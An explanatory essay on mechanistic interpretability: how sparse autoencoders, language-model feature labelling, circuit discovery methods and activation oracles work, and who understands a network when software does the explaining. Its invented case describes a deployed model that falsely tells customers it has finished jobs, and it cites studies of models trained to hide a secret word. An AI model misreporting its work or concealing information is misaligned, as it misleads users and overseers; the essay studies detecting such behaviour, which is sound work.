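# Who understands a neural network when automated tools explain it

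## Features, circuits and the question of who understands

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the computations inside a neural network to try to explain how it produces its behaviour. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure adjusts them gradually until the network does some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. People write this procedure but not the method the network ends up using. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what networks can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and they expect that it may widen.

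For most of the history of interpretability research, people picked out a part of a network, guessed what it did and ran an experiment to test the guess. Software now does much of this work. Programs split a network's activity into parts, language models describe the parts in words, and other language models choose the experiments and write the report. This raises the question of who, if anyone, understands the network afterwards, which hardly came up when the same people did the work and wrote the explanation.

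### Inside a network

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it using attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which rework the information at a single position. The numbers these components produce are the network's activations, which differ with every text, unlike its parameters, which stay fixed once training ends.

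Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can precisely read and alter every number in a neural network, and repeat any experiment exactly, and still not understand it.

Neurons, the individual units of an MLP block, are hard to interpret one at a time because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own pattern across many units. This works so long as only a few concepts are active at once. Each pattern is a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the network's internal activity that respond to some recognisable pattern, such as French text or words of praise. Barez and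 colleagues' definition also requires that turning a feature up or down change how the network behaves with respect to the concept.

The commonest tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two layers. The encoder turns a set of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the few entries that are not. In symbols,

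h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where h(x) stands for the activations on text x, each φ is a fixed direction from the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and each α is the strength of that direction on this text. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many directions at once. What comes out is a dictionary without definitions: the directions have numbers, and somebody or something still has to write a feature label that describes in words what each one responds to.

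Rebuilding a model's activations from features loses a lot of information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. Strictly speaking, an explanation in terms of features therefore describes a degraded copy of the model, and researchers must do further work to find out whether the missing part matters for the behaviour in question.

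Features and components work together, and a circuit is a set of network components that jointly produce a given behaviour. People usually draw a circuit as a diagram, with points for the components and arrows for the information flowing between them. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for finding a circuit: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypotheses.

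### A circuit worked out by hand

The best-known example of people doing all three steps themselves is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". On prompts like this, it scores the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time. A person could do the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that appears twice and saying the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's heads do roughly this.

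They started at the output and worked backwards. Their main method was path patching, in which they ran the model on the sentence but replaced the activations along one chosen route between components with those from a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for Mary shrinks, that route was carrying information needed for the task.

The first search found three heads in the late layers that push the output directly towards Mary. These heads attend mostly to the token "Mary", which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads Name Mover Heads.

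Using path patching, the researchers found four heads in the middle layers that steer the Name Movers' attention to Mary and not to John. When they replaced these heads' contribution, the Name Movers' attention shifted back towards the first "John", so they called them S-Inhibition Heads, with S standing for the subject of the sentence. These heads depend on earlier heads that detect a repeated name. Duplicate Token Heads attend directly to the first occurrence, while Induction Heads detect the repetition indirectly, together with Previous Token Heads. The researchers built sentences that varied the name and its position separately, and found that the early heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John", with the name itself mattering less.

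Two more classes of heads did not fit this simple account. Negative Name Mover Heads push the model away from the right answer. The researchers speculate that this may make it less confident when it is wrong. When they knocked out all the Name Movers at once, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the model's preference for Mary fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally do something else, had taken over the role. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these and named them Backup Name Mover Heads.

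When everything outside its 26 heads was knocked out, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. A harder check removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the damage. Random removals gave similar results in both, but a search designed to find differences found large ones, so the circuit is incomplete. A prediction based on the circuit held up better. If the model works by spotting duplicates, a second mention of Mary should make it choose John more often. When the researchers added a sentence about Mary having a good day, the rate at which the model preferred John rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a control sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. They also list what they do not understand, including why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where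 they do and what the MLP blocks contribute, and which checks they skipped for lack of time.

This is the older way of working at its best. The researchers could say what they thought each part of the circuit did, what experiment had persuaded them, and how sure they were. The work was slow, and such results were rare. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, an interview with three of the researchers, Nanda called this one "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare research of this kind to the life sciences, where finding a mechanism is a collective practice that depends on shared skills, tools and concepts. "By hand" therefore means that people did the steps, though any one of them may have understood only part of the result.

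### Having an explanation and understanding by means of it

The indirect-object circuit is now widely known. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a test case, partly because there is a published mechanism to compare against. Language models can also recite that mechanism. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 lists the main classes of head as the literature reports them. GPT-5 credits the work to Anthropic, though the researchers were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. It also describes the S-Inhibition Heads as suppressing the score of the subject's name, which omits a step that Wang and colleagues worked hard to establish, that these heads act on the Name Movers' attention. Someone who had only this summary would have no reason to expect that cutting the link between the S-Inhibition Heads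 and the Name Movers would disrupt the circuit.

Someone can have a fairly good explanation of a neural network on file without understanding the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat understanding something as grasping an accurate explanation of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) makes a similar distinction between a street map and the understanding it helps a person gain of how Midtown Manhattan fits together.

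Knowing that an explanation is true brings a person closer to understanding than merely having a record of it, but it isn't enough. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, describes taking his Volkswagen to a mechanic because none of the gauges work. The mechanic says the ignition switch is bad. Grimm now has excellent reason to believe that the switch caused the failure, but no idea how it could. More testimony may not help. A student can accept every line of a proof on the teacher's word, along with the teacher's account of why each line matters, without seeing how the theorem depends on any of it.

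The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. In Grimm's example, you find a warm refrigerator, see that its cord is pulled out, and feel that you understand why it is warm. But if it short-circuited first and somebody then unplugged it for fear of fire, you don't understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the psychologist Frank Keil's finding that people often believe they know how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward when they are badly wrong. The philosopher Henk de Regt concludes that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A fluent machine-written report is well suited to producing the feeling, whether or not it also produces understanding.

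### What if things had been different?

Grimm explains what the car owner lacks by borrowing from the philosopher of science James Woodward. For Woodward (1997), a good explanation shows both that an event was to be expected and how the outcome would have changed under different conditions, so it answers a range of "what if things had been different" questions. Grimm applies this idea to the person rather than the explanation. Grasping how one thing depends on another means being able to say how a change in one would affect the other. The mechanic can say whether the gauges would come back if he bypassed the switch, but the owner who merely trusts him can say little more than that the gauges would have worked if the switch had been good.

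This gives a test that suits neural networks, because researchers can make the changes and see who was right. The extra sentence about Mary was a question of this kind. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making in nearly the same terms, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals.

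A program can do well on the test by storing answers. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past observations and gets 83% of a set of questions right. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's law, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. If understanding consists in scoring well, LOOK-UP understands falling better. But if the score is only evidence of understanding, one may well prefer EQUATION because, unlike the table, it represents how distance depends on time. Asking questions that nobody has answered in advance fixes the test in practice, but does not settle whether a high score is understanding or only evidence of it.

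Many philosophers think understanding requires something they call grasping, but they disagree about what it adds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Hills takes it to be a kind of cognitive control, the ability to draw one's own inferences from the relation between a claim and its reasons. Linda Zagzebski thinks each person has to see for themselves. Kareem Khalifa replies that the abilities involved are "especially unspecial", just those scientists ordinarily use to weigh explanations against evidence. Chen and colleagues add that some recent writers tie understanding to conscious imagination. If grasping is just the ability to answer new what-if questions, a program could have it as well as a person could, but if it requires first-hand insight or experience, some candidates may be ruled out before anyone has tested them.

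Suppose your house burned down and, by luck, you consulted the only correct account of the fire among several plausible ones. Duncan Pritchard holds that you can understand why the house burned even though you do not know why. Grimm thinks understanding and knowledge go together, and that a true story from an unreliable source gives you neither. The disagreement matters to anyone reading explanations that software produces by the hundred thousand, some right and some wrong.

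### An invented case: twelve features out of a million

Kästner and Crook argue that people who judge a system's safety should want to understand it as well as test it. Nobody can test every input, so anticipating what the system will do in new situations requires knowing how its parts work together. Their example is CLIP, an image model that would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this. Researchers could make sense of it once they had found units inside the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

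In a hypothetical case, a company wants to release a model that does office work for its customers. In trials, the model sometimes tells a customer that it has finished a job when it has not. The company trains a sparse autoencoder on the model and gets one million features, and a language model writes a label for each. An interpretability agent (a language model that chooses and runs experiments on a network and writes up what it finds) then searches for the source of the false reports. According to its write-up, the behaviour depends on twelve of the features, and suppressing them stops it. The company's safety report relies on this finding.

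Four researchers each check a part:

- Ines reads texts on which the twelve features are strongly active and compares them with the labels.
- Tomas repeats a sample of the agent's interventions.
- Ruth measures how much of the model's activity the sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild.
- Karim goes through the agent's code and its record of experiments.

Each person finds their own part in reasonably good shape, but none has checked anyone else's, and none could explain from start to finish how the twelve features produce a false report. A committee then has to decide whether to release the model, and its chair has to sign the decision.

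The chair needs to know whether the model would still claim to have finished if the customer asked to see the work. The chair also needs to know whether other features would take over, as the Backup Name Movers did in GPT-2 small, if engineers permanently suppressed the twelve features.

Chen and colleagues advise anyone making claims about understanding to say which system they mean. They distinguish a trained model by itself, a model with access to tools or human instructions, and a distributed system whose understanding need not belong to any one member. They put the question "Does the scientific community understand consciousness?" in the last class. The invented case has four candidates: the reader, such as the chair with the safety report in front of her; the explaining model, whether the one that wrote the labels or the agent that ran the experiments; the four researchers as a group;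 and a person with the tools, such as Tomas with the feature dictionary open and the agent ready to run whatever he asks for. More than one of them may understand the model, or none may.

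## How language models label features and answer questions about them

The company in the invented case has a dictionary of one million features. A person who spent one minute on each would need about eight working years to label them all, so language models do it instead. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of a million labels at $200. The method goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Later researchers kept most of the steps but labelled the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons.

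### From texts to a label

First, a program runs the network over a large body of text and records how active each feature is on every token. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens, which was too few for some features. In one dictionary with 131,000 features per layer, 15% were never active and another 15% were active 200 times or fewer.

The program then picks passages to show the explainer. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the twenty that activated the neuron most strongly, along with the neuron's activity on each token. GPT-4 then wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to. Paulo and colleagues give their explainer forty passages of 32 tokens each, with the active words marked.

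An explainer model that sees only the passages that activate a feature most strongly tends to write a precise label that misses the feature's weaker activity. If the passages come evenly from all levels of activity, the label can become too broad to mean much. Features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context are likely to get poor labels either way.

The images that activate a feature most strongly can also mislead the explainer. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, labelled features of image models. One feature responded to flowering branches, but its strongest images also had birds, and the explainer wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." They then tried a method that doesn't use those images. They showed the model a blank white image, added the feature's direction to its activations and asked it what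 it saw. They examined the 300 features on which this method and the usual one differed most. With one way of highlighting the images, the usual method labelled a background feature as an animal 125 times, and the new method never did. These features were picked for the largest differences, so the error must be rarer overall. The new method did worse on most other measures, and combining the two gave the best labels.

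### Scoring a label

Bills and colleagues needed a way to check 307,200 labels without reading them. They gave each label to a second copy of GPT-4, which had no access to the neuron's real activity and had to predict it token by token. The score is the correlation between prediction and fact:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)² ]

Here aᵢ is the real activity on token i, sᵢ is the predicted activity, and the barred letters are averages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and a score of 0 means the prediction is no help.

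Bills and colleagues found a "don't stop" neuron. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only when it follows "don't", and the explainer labels it "the word 'stop'". The numbers below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| | They | said | don't | stop | now | The | bus | will | stop | here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
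| Predicted from the label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

On the first sentence alone, the predicted activity matches the real activity, so the label scores 1. Over both sentences, the real activity averages 0.8 and the predicted activity averages 1.6. The score's numerator is 51.2 and its denominator is √(102.4 × 57.6) = 76.8, so including the sentence with the bus lowers the label's score to about 0.67.

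Most tests don't include passages like the bus example. A feature is active so rarely that a random sample of text may not activate it at all, so Bills and colleagues also scored labels on a mixture of random passages and those that activated the feature most strongly. Few random passages contain the word "stop", so a label that is too broad in this way can still score highly.

Even so, most scores were low. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had a label scoring at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's labels were worse than the ones people wrote. The scores were low partly because the neurons themselves were hard to describe. When the researchers searched one layer for directions that were easier to describe, the average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718. This is one reason to label sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.

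Paulo and colleagues think a label should above all separate the passages that activate a feature from those that don't, because any one feature is inactive on more than 99.99% of passages. In their detection test, a scorer reads the label and five passages at a time, then picks out the passages that should activate the feature. A common summary of the results is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of other passages that it rejects. Suppose a feature activates on "don't stop", and the test uses five passages containing that phrase and five random ones without the word "stop". The label "the word 'stop'" scores 100%. If three of the random passages instead mention a bus stop, the scorer still accepts all five activating passages but rejects only two of the other five, so balanced accuracy falls to 70%.

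A related test, called fuzzing, marks particular words in each passage, and the scorer judges whether those words activate the feature. A label that names the right word but leaves out the context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both tests.

Two further tests score how well each passage fits the label. One measures how much better a language model predicts the passage after reading the label. The other compares the label and the passage as lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen exciting passage scores higher than a randomly chosen non-exciting one. If three exciting passages score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and three non-exciting passages score 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1, the exciting passage scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs,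 for an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Testing and revising the labels

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations of a feature before writing its label, so it can detect omissions that an explainer would not notice if it wrote the label in one step. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes new text that should activate the feature, and the program measures the feature's activation on that text. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or rewrites the explanation, or tries another text. The accepted explanations go into the final label.

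They compared the results with labels that GPT-5 also wrote in the style of Neuronpedia, a public website of features and machine-written descriptions. One feature had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't".

Han and colleagues used two measures. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between predicted and real activity on new passages. To measure generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from the label alone. The score is the share of those sentences that push the feature above half of its highest recorded activity. Averaged over the three models and four layers they tested, predictive accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.71, but generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59. The ordinary labels predicted activity on existing text fairly well,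 but about 70% of the sentences written from them failed to push the feature past that threshold. Generative accuracy is closer to the what-if test of understanding, because it requires a prediction about text that nobody has yet run through the network.

The study covers only 120 features, and the gains were uneven. In one layer of Qwen3-4b, generative accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.23, which is still poor. Some of the more precise labels are also hard to read, such as one that begins "m-final subword detector (case-/domain-agnostic) with vowel+m hierarchy". Ines could check such a label against a list of passages, but the chair of the release committee would probably learn nothing from it.

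The company in the invented case also had to find twelve relevant features among a million. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) automates this search as well. A user asks in ordinary words for features related to, say, Spanish. One agent runs groups of prompts through the network, looks for features much more active on one group than on the others, and has a language model screen the candidates. In a test on families of languages, between 0.2% and 4% of candidates passed the screening. A second agent then tests and revises a label for each feature, ordering the versions by their average rank across seven measures.

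The search found two of the four neurons that other researchers had identified by hand in a small network. It took under two minutes, compared with about a day for a person. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say it missed the other two because of what it compares and measures.

Their evidence that revision improves labels is weaker than it looks. A revised label was the best one for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini did the revising, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label was compared with up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised label would win about 80% of the time by chance. By that measure, only Claude's revisions did better than chance, by a small margin and on just 60 features. The 80% figure is only a rough baseline because revisions of the same label resemble each other. A fair test would compare one final label with one original.

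Revision at least leaves a record of what the agent tried. It cost 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.02 cents for a single attempt. Revision would cost about $6,100 for the company's million features and a few cents for the twelve in the safety report.

### A stricter language for labels

Labels written in ordinary language are imprecise. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), Boggust, Ren and colleagues write them in a small formal language instead. A label can specify an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category such as colours, and it can restrict the match to a context such as politics. For example, the label `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches any time of day followed by "p.m."

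These labels scored about as well as ordinary ones and were shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 139 and 55 for two standard methods. They were also more repeatable. When the researchers had each method label the same feature several times from different samples of passages, the formal labels came out identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the ordinary ones. Even in the formal language, the wording usually changed with a new sample, though differently worded labels can mean the same thing.

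Boggust and colleagues also tested the labels on human readers, which few others do. They gave 24 AI experts the labels of 12 features and asked for three phrases that would activate each feature and one near miss that would not. The formal labels did at least as well as ordinary ones on 9 of the 12 features. One feature was active on variants of "expected to", and its ordinary label added a remark about anticipation. This led a participant to offer a sentence that merely mentions the phrase "expected to" as a near miss, but it strongly activated the feature. In two cases the formal label was too terse. For example, one feature was active on days of the week within full sentences, but many participants wrote only "Monday", which barely activated it.

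The researchers picked features whose labels were accurate in both forms, so the study shows how much readers can learn from a good label, but not how often labels are good. It also shows that people can misread an accurate label, and no automatic score would detect that.

### What a high score leaves out

All of these tests concern the texts that activate a feature, not what the rest of the network does with it. OpenAI's announcement of the 2023 work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, but its label and score would be the same either way. OpenAI adds that even high-scoring explanations could fail on unfamiliar text, "since they are simply describing a correlation".

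Bills and colleagues did have a test that reached further. They replaced a neuron's real activity with the activity predicted from its label and looked at how much the network's output changed:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D(predicted) is the average change in the network's output probabilities when the predicted activity replaces the real activity, and D(average) is the change when the neuron is held at its average value. A score of 1 means the network behaves the same with the predicted activity as with the real activity. The test took a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

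In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that refer to the labelled concept and no others, and whether it played a causal part in how the network handles that concept. Even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no such causal effect. The result does not carry over directly to sparse autoencoders and newer explainers, because the study tested neurons with labels from 2023.

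Some of the newer results support the same conclusion, though. In one of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's examples, the original label described talk about knowledge and technology and scored 0.89 on detection. But texts that fitted the label activated the feature no more than control texts did, and the feature turned out to respond to informal French. For another feature, the labels "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies" both got a perfect detection score of 1.00. The system correctly flagged that feature as responding to several unrelated things, but someone who had seen only one of the labels and its score would have had no reason to suspect this. Each of these detection scores is based on about ten passages.

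A low score can also be misleading. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the network produce words about reputation. No simple description of the texts that activate it works well, and its detection score was 0.6, not far above guessing. They introduced intervention scoring to catch such features. They turn the feature up, let the network write, and measure how much easier this makes it for a language model to guess the label. This partly answers the criticism, at least for features with an obvious effect on the output.

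In the invented case, Ines reads texts on which the twelve features are strongly active. The label "the word 'stop'" would look perfect on that evidence. She would learn more from texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature. Tomas repeats the interventions, which can show that suppressing the features stops the false reports. Readers of the safety report will naturally conclude that the features cause false reports *because* they represent what their labels describe, but neither Ines nor Tomas tests that claim.

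### Asking questions without labels

Another approach skips the dictionary of labels and trains a language model to read activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, run a model on some text, copy its activations, and insert them into a second model's prompt along with a question in plain English. The prompt contains placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the program adds one copied activation, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, at each placeholder:

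h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

The vertical bars denote the length of a vector, so the formula keeps the direction of v but scales it to the length of h. The oracle then writes its answer as a language model normally does. It starts as a copy of the model under study and is trained on about a million examples, in which it answers questions about a model's instructions, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or guesses the words that came before or after.

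The main tests differed from the training. In one, the researchers questioned the oracle about 20 models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous technique that looked inside the model. On a task about hidden instructions, it got 59%, compared with 52%. The older techniques needed tuning for each task, while the oracle needed only one question.

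Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often gives wrong answers, and that it answers even when it has little evidence because it wasn't trained to express doubt. They also note that it doesn't explain the mechanism.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may answer correctly by reconstructing the original text from the activations. If it reports that a customer is angry, it may only have recovered the customer's message, which anyone could have read. To avoid this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people and then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a model without the oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.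 So oracles can recover information that is not in the text, but not reliably.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to let people ask questions about a model in plain language and also inspect the information used to answer them. They use two networks. For each token, the encoder converts the model's activations into a list of the 16 strongest concepts from a set of 32,768. The decoder, an adapted copy of the model under study, takes that list and a question and writes the answer. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it can't tailor the list to a convenient answer. The decoder doesn't receive the original activations, so all its information about the model's internal state comes from the list.

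The encoder and decoder first learn together to predict how a piece of web text continues. The encoder is then frozen, and the decoder is trained on questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. On gender and age, two attributes left out of this training, the decoder did about as well as one with full access to the activations, once the first stage had covered 36 million tokens. On some harder tasks, its limited access to the activations made it less accurate.

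Anyone who doubts one of the decoder's answers can look at the concepts behind it. When a model refuses a harmful request, its reply usually mentions the user's safety, but the decoder's explanation mentioned legal liability, and concepts whose labels mention liability were active. Huang, Choi and colleagues treat this as a lead to investigate, not as proof of the model's motive.

But the concept labels come from the same sort of pipeline as other feature labels, so they have the same weaknesses. In one case, the decoder had to answer whether the model took its user to be a man. Two of the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", though the user had asked about hormonal imbalances and mentioned neither name. A reader can guess that these concepts have something to do with men, but the labels don't include that connection. They describe the texts that activate the concepts,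 and the decoder may be using the concepts for something broader.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post by one of the researchers on this project, describes the aim as having "some agent (the AI assistant)" understand the model completely. It describes sparse lists of concepts as valuable because people can inspect them. It also suggests rewarding the assistant for how well people do after reading its answers, possibly with another language model in place of the people.

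Suppose Tomas runs the company's model on a conversation in which the customer asks to see the work, and then asks an oracle whether the model believes the job is finished. He gets a sentence in reply, but to find out whether it is true he still needs other evidence, such as the customer's files or a further experiment. With a concept decoder, he would also have up to 16 labelled concepts per token to look through.

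The table sets out who or what does each step, and what is left for a person to read.

| Step | Who or what does it | What a human reads |
|---|---|---|
| Record each feature's activity on a large body of text | A program | Usually nothing |
| Choose passages for the explainer | A program, by a rule that researchers set | The passages, for the few features that someone looks up |
| Write the label | The explainer, a language model | A phrase or a formal pattern |
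| Score the label | The scorer, a language model, and a program that compares its predictions with the facts | One or more numbers per feature |
| Test and revise the label | An agent such as SAGE | The final label, and the record of tests if someone opens it |
| Check what the feature does to the output | A researcher or an agent that turns the feature up or down | The network's text with and without the change |
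| Answer a question with an activation oracle | A language model trained to read activations | The answer only |
| Answer a question with a concept decoder | An encoder that picks concepts and a decoder that writes the answer | The answer, and up to 16 machine-labelled concepts per token |

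## How software finds circuits and agents explain them

The safety report in the invented case claims that twelve features jointly produce the false reports. Feature labels alone can't establish this, because it is a claim about a circuit. Someone has to find which parts of the network the behaviour depends on, and then work out what each part does. Programs have done much of the first job, called circuit discovery, since 2023. People did the second by hand for longer, and the agents that now attempt it still make many mistakes.

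### Finding the parts

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps that researchers tend to follow when they find circuits by hand. They choose a behaviour, prompts that bring it out, and a measure of how well the network performs it. They decide how finely to divide the network, for example into attention heads and MLP blocks. Then they repeatedly replace activations to see which parts they can remove without losing the behaviour. This last step takes a lot of time, and Conmy and colleagues automated it with a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

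One test case for ACDC was GPT-2 small's handling of prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model continues with 18 or a higher number. ACDC also needs a second set of prompts in which the behaviour is absent. In this test, the first year in those prompts ends in 01, so almost any continuation makes sense. ACDC treats the network as a graph in which each edge is a route from one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at the level of detail used in the test.

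ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. For each edge coming into a component, it swaps in the activation from the second set of prompts and measures how far the network's predictions move. It removes the edge for good if

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

Here G is the full network, H is what remains of it so far, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. D is the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of predicted probabilities differs from another. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence is currently 0.10. ACDC removes an edge if doing so would raise the divergence to 0.12, but keeps it if doing so would raise the divergence to 0.30. On the war prompts, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

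ACDC never restores an edge it has removed, so the order of the tests can matter. Suppose two heads do the same job and either one is enough. ACDC removes the first without affecting the behaviour, but then can't remove the second, so the finished circuit shows only one of them. If an engineer disabled that head in the full network, the behaviour would continue. The chair's question about whether other features would take over from the twelve concerns this kind of gap.

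Conmy and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the measure and the second set of prompts. On the indirect-object task, ACDC missed the Negative Name Mover Heads when the measure was the model's preference for the right name. Those heads push against the right answer, so a search for parts that help tends to discard them.

ACDC has to run the network again for every edge it tests, which is expensive for large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of every edge at once:

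edge score = (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

where e is the activation that the edge carries on the ordinary prompt, e′ is its activation on the other prompt, and L is the measure of the behaviour. The last term is the gradient, the rate at which L changes as the activation changes. The method needs two runs of the network and one backward pass to compute the gradients, however many edges there are. Researchers then rank the edges by the size of their scores and keep the top ones.

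The formula assumes that L changes in a straight line between the two activations, which is often false. On a network small enough for the true effects to be measured, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in those effects and overstated them about twofold. The method still recovered human-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that the edges only have to be ranked in roughly the right order. But *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) points out that the approximation can also miss important interactions between components. Syed and colleagues recommend using it to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

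A third family of methods learns, by gradual adjustment, which edges to switch off, much as a network learns its parameters. One such method has worked on a model with 13 billion parameters, about 100 times larger than the usual models in automated discovery.

All of these methods produce a diagram of heads and blocks that someone still has to interpret. A newer approach builds the diagram from features instead. Barez and colleagues describe Circuit Tracer, which replaces a model's MLP blocks with a substitute built from features and maps how the features active on a single prompt influence one another. The features can come with labels, which make the map easier to read. But the map describes the substitute, not the original model, and may have too many points for anyone to understand.

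In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort the features into groups by reading their labels. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, each requiring an intermediate step, the model produced a group for that step. They then had it annotate 1,000 maps made from Wikipedia text, and another model picked out the ones worth a person's time. *ADAG* (2026) groups features by how they influence one another and writes a description of each group. In pipelines like these, a person might see only the few maps that a model has selected.

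### An agent that explains the parts

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by Tal Haklay and colleagues, starts where circuit discovery ends. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of a known circuit and asked it what each one did. They chose six circuits that people had already explained in print:

- indirect objects, in GPT-2 small and again in a model called Pythia-160M
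- the war dates
- acronyms
- the colours of objects
- which object is in which box, in LLaMA-7B

The circuits had between 8 and 64 parts, which the original researchers had sorted into two to seven groups by function.

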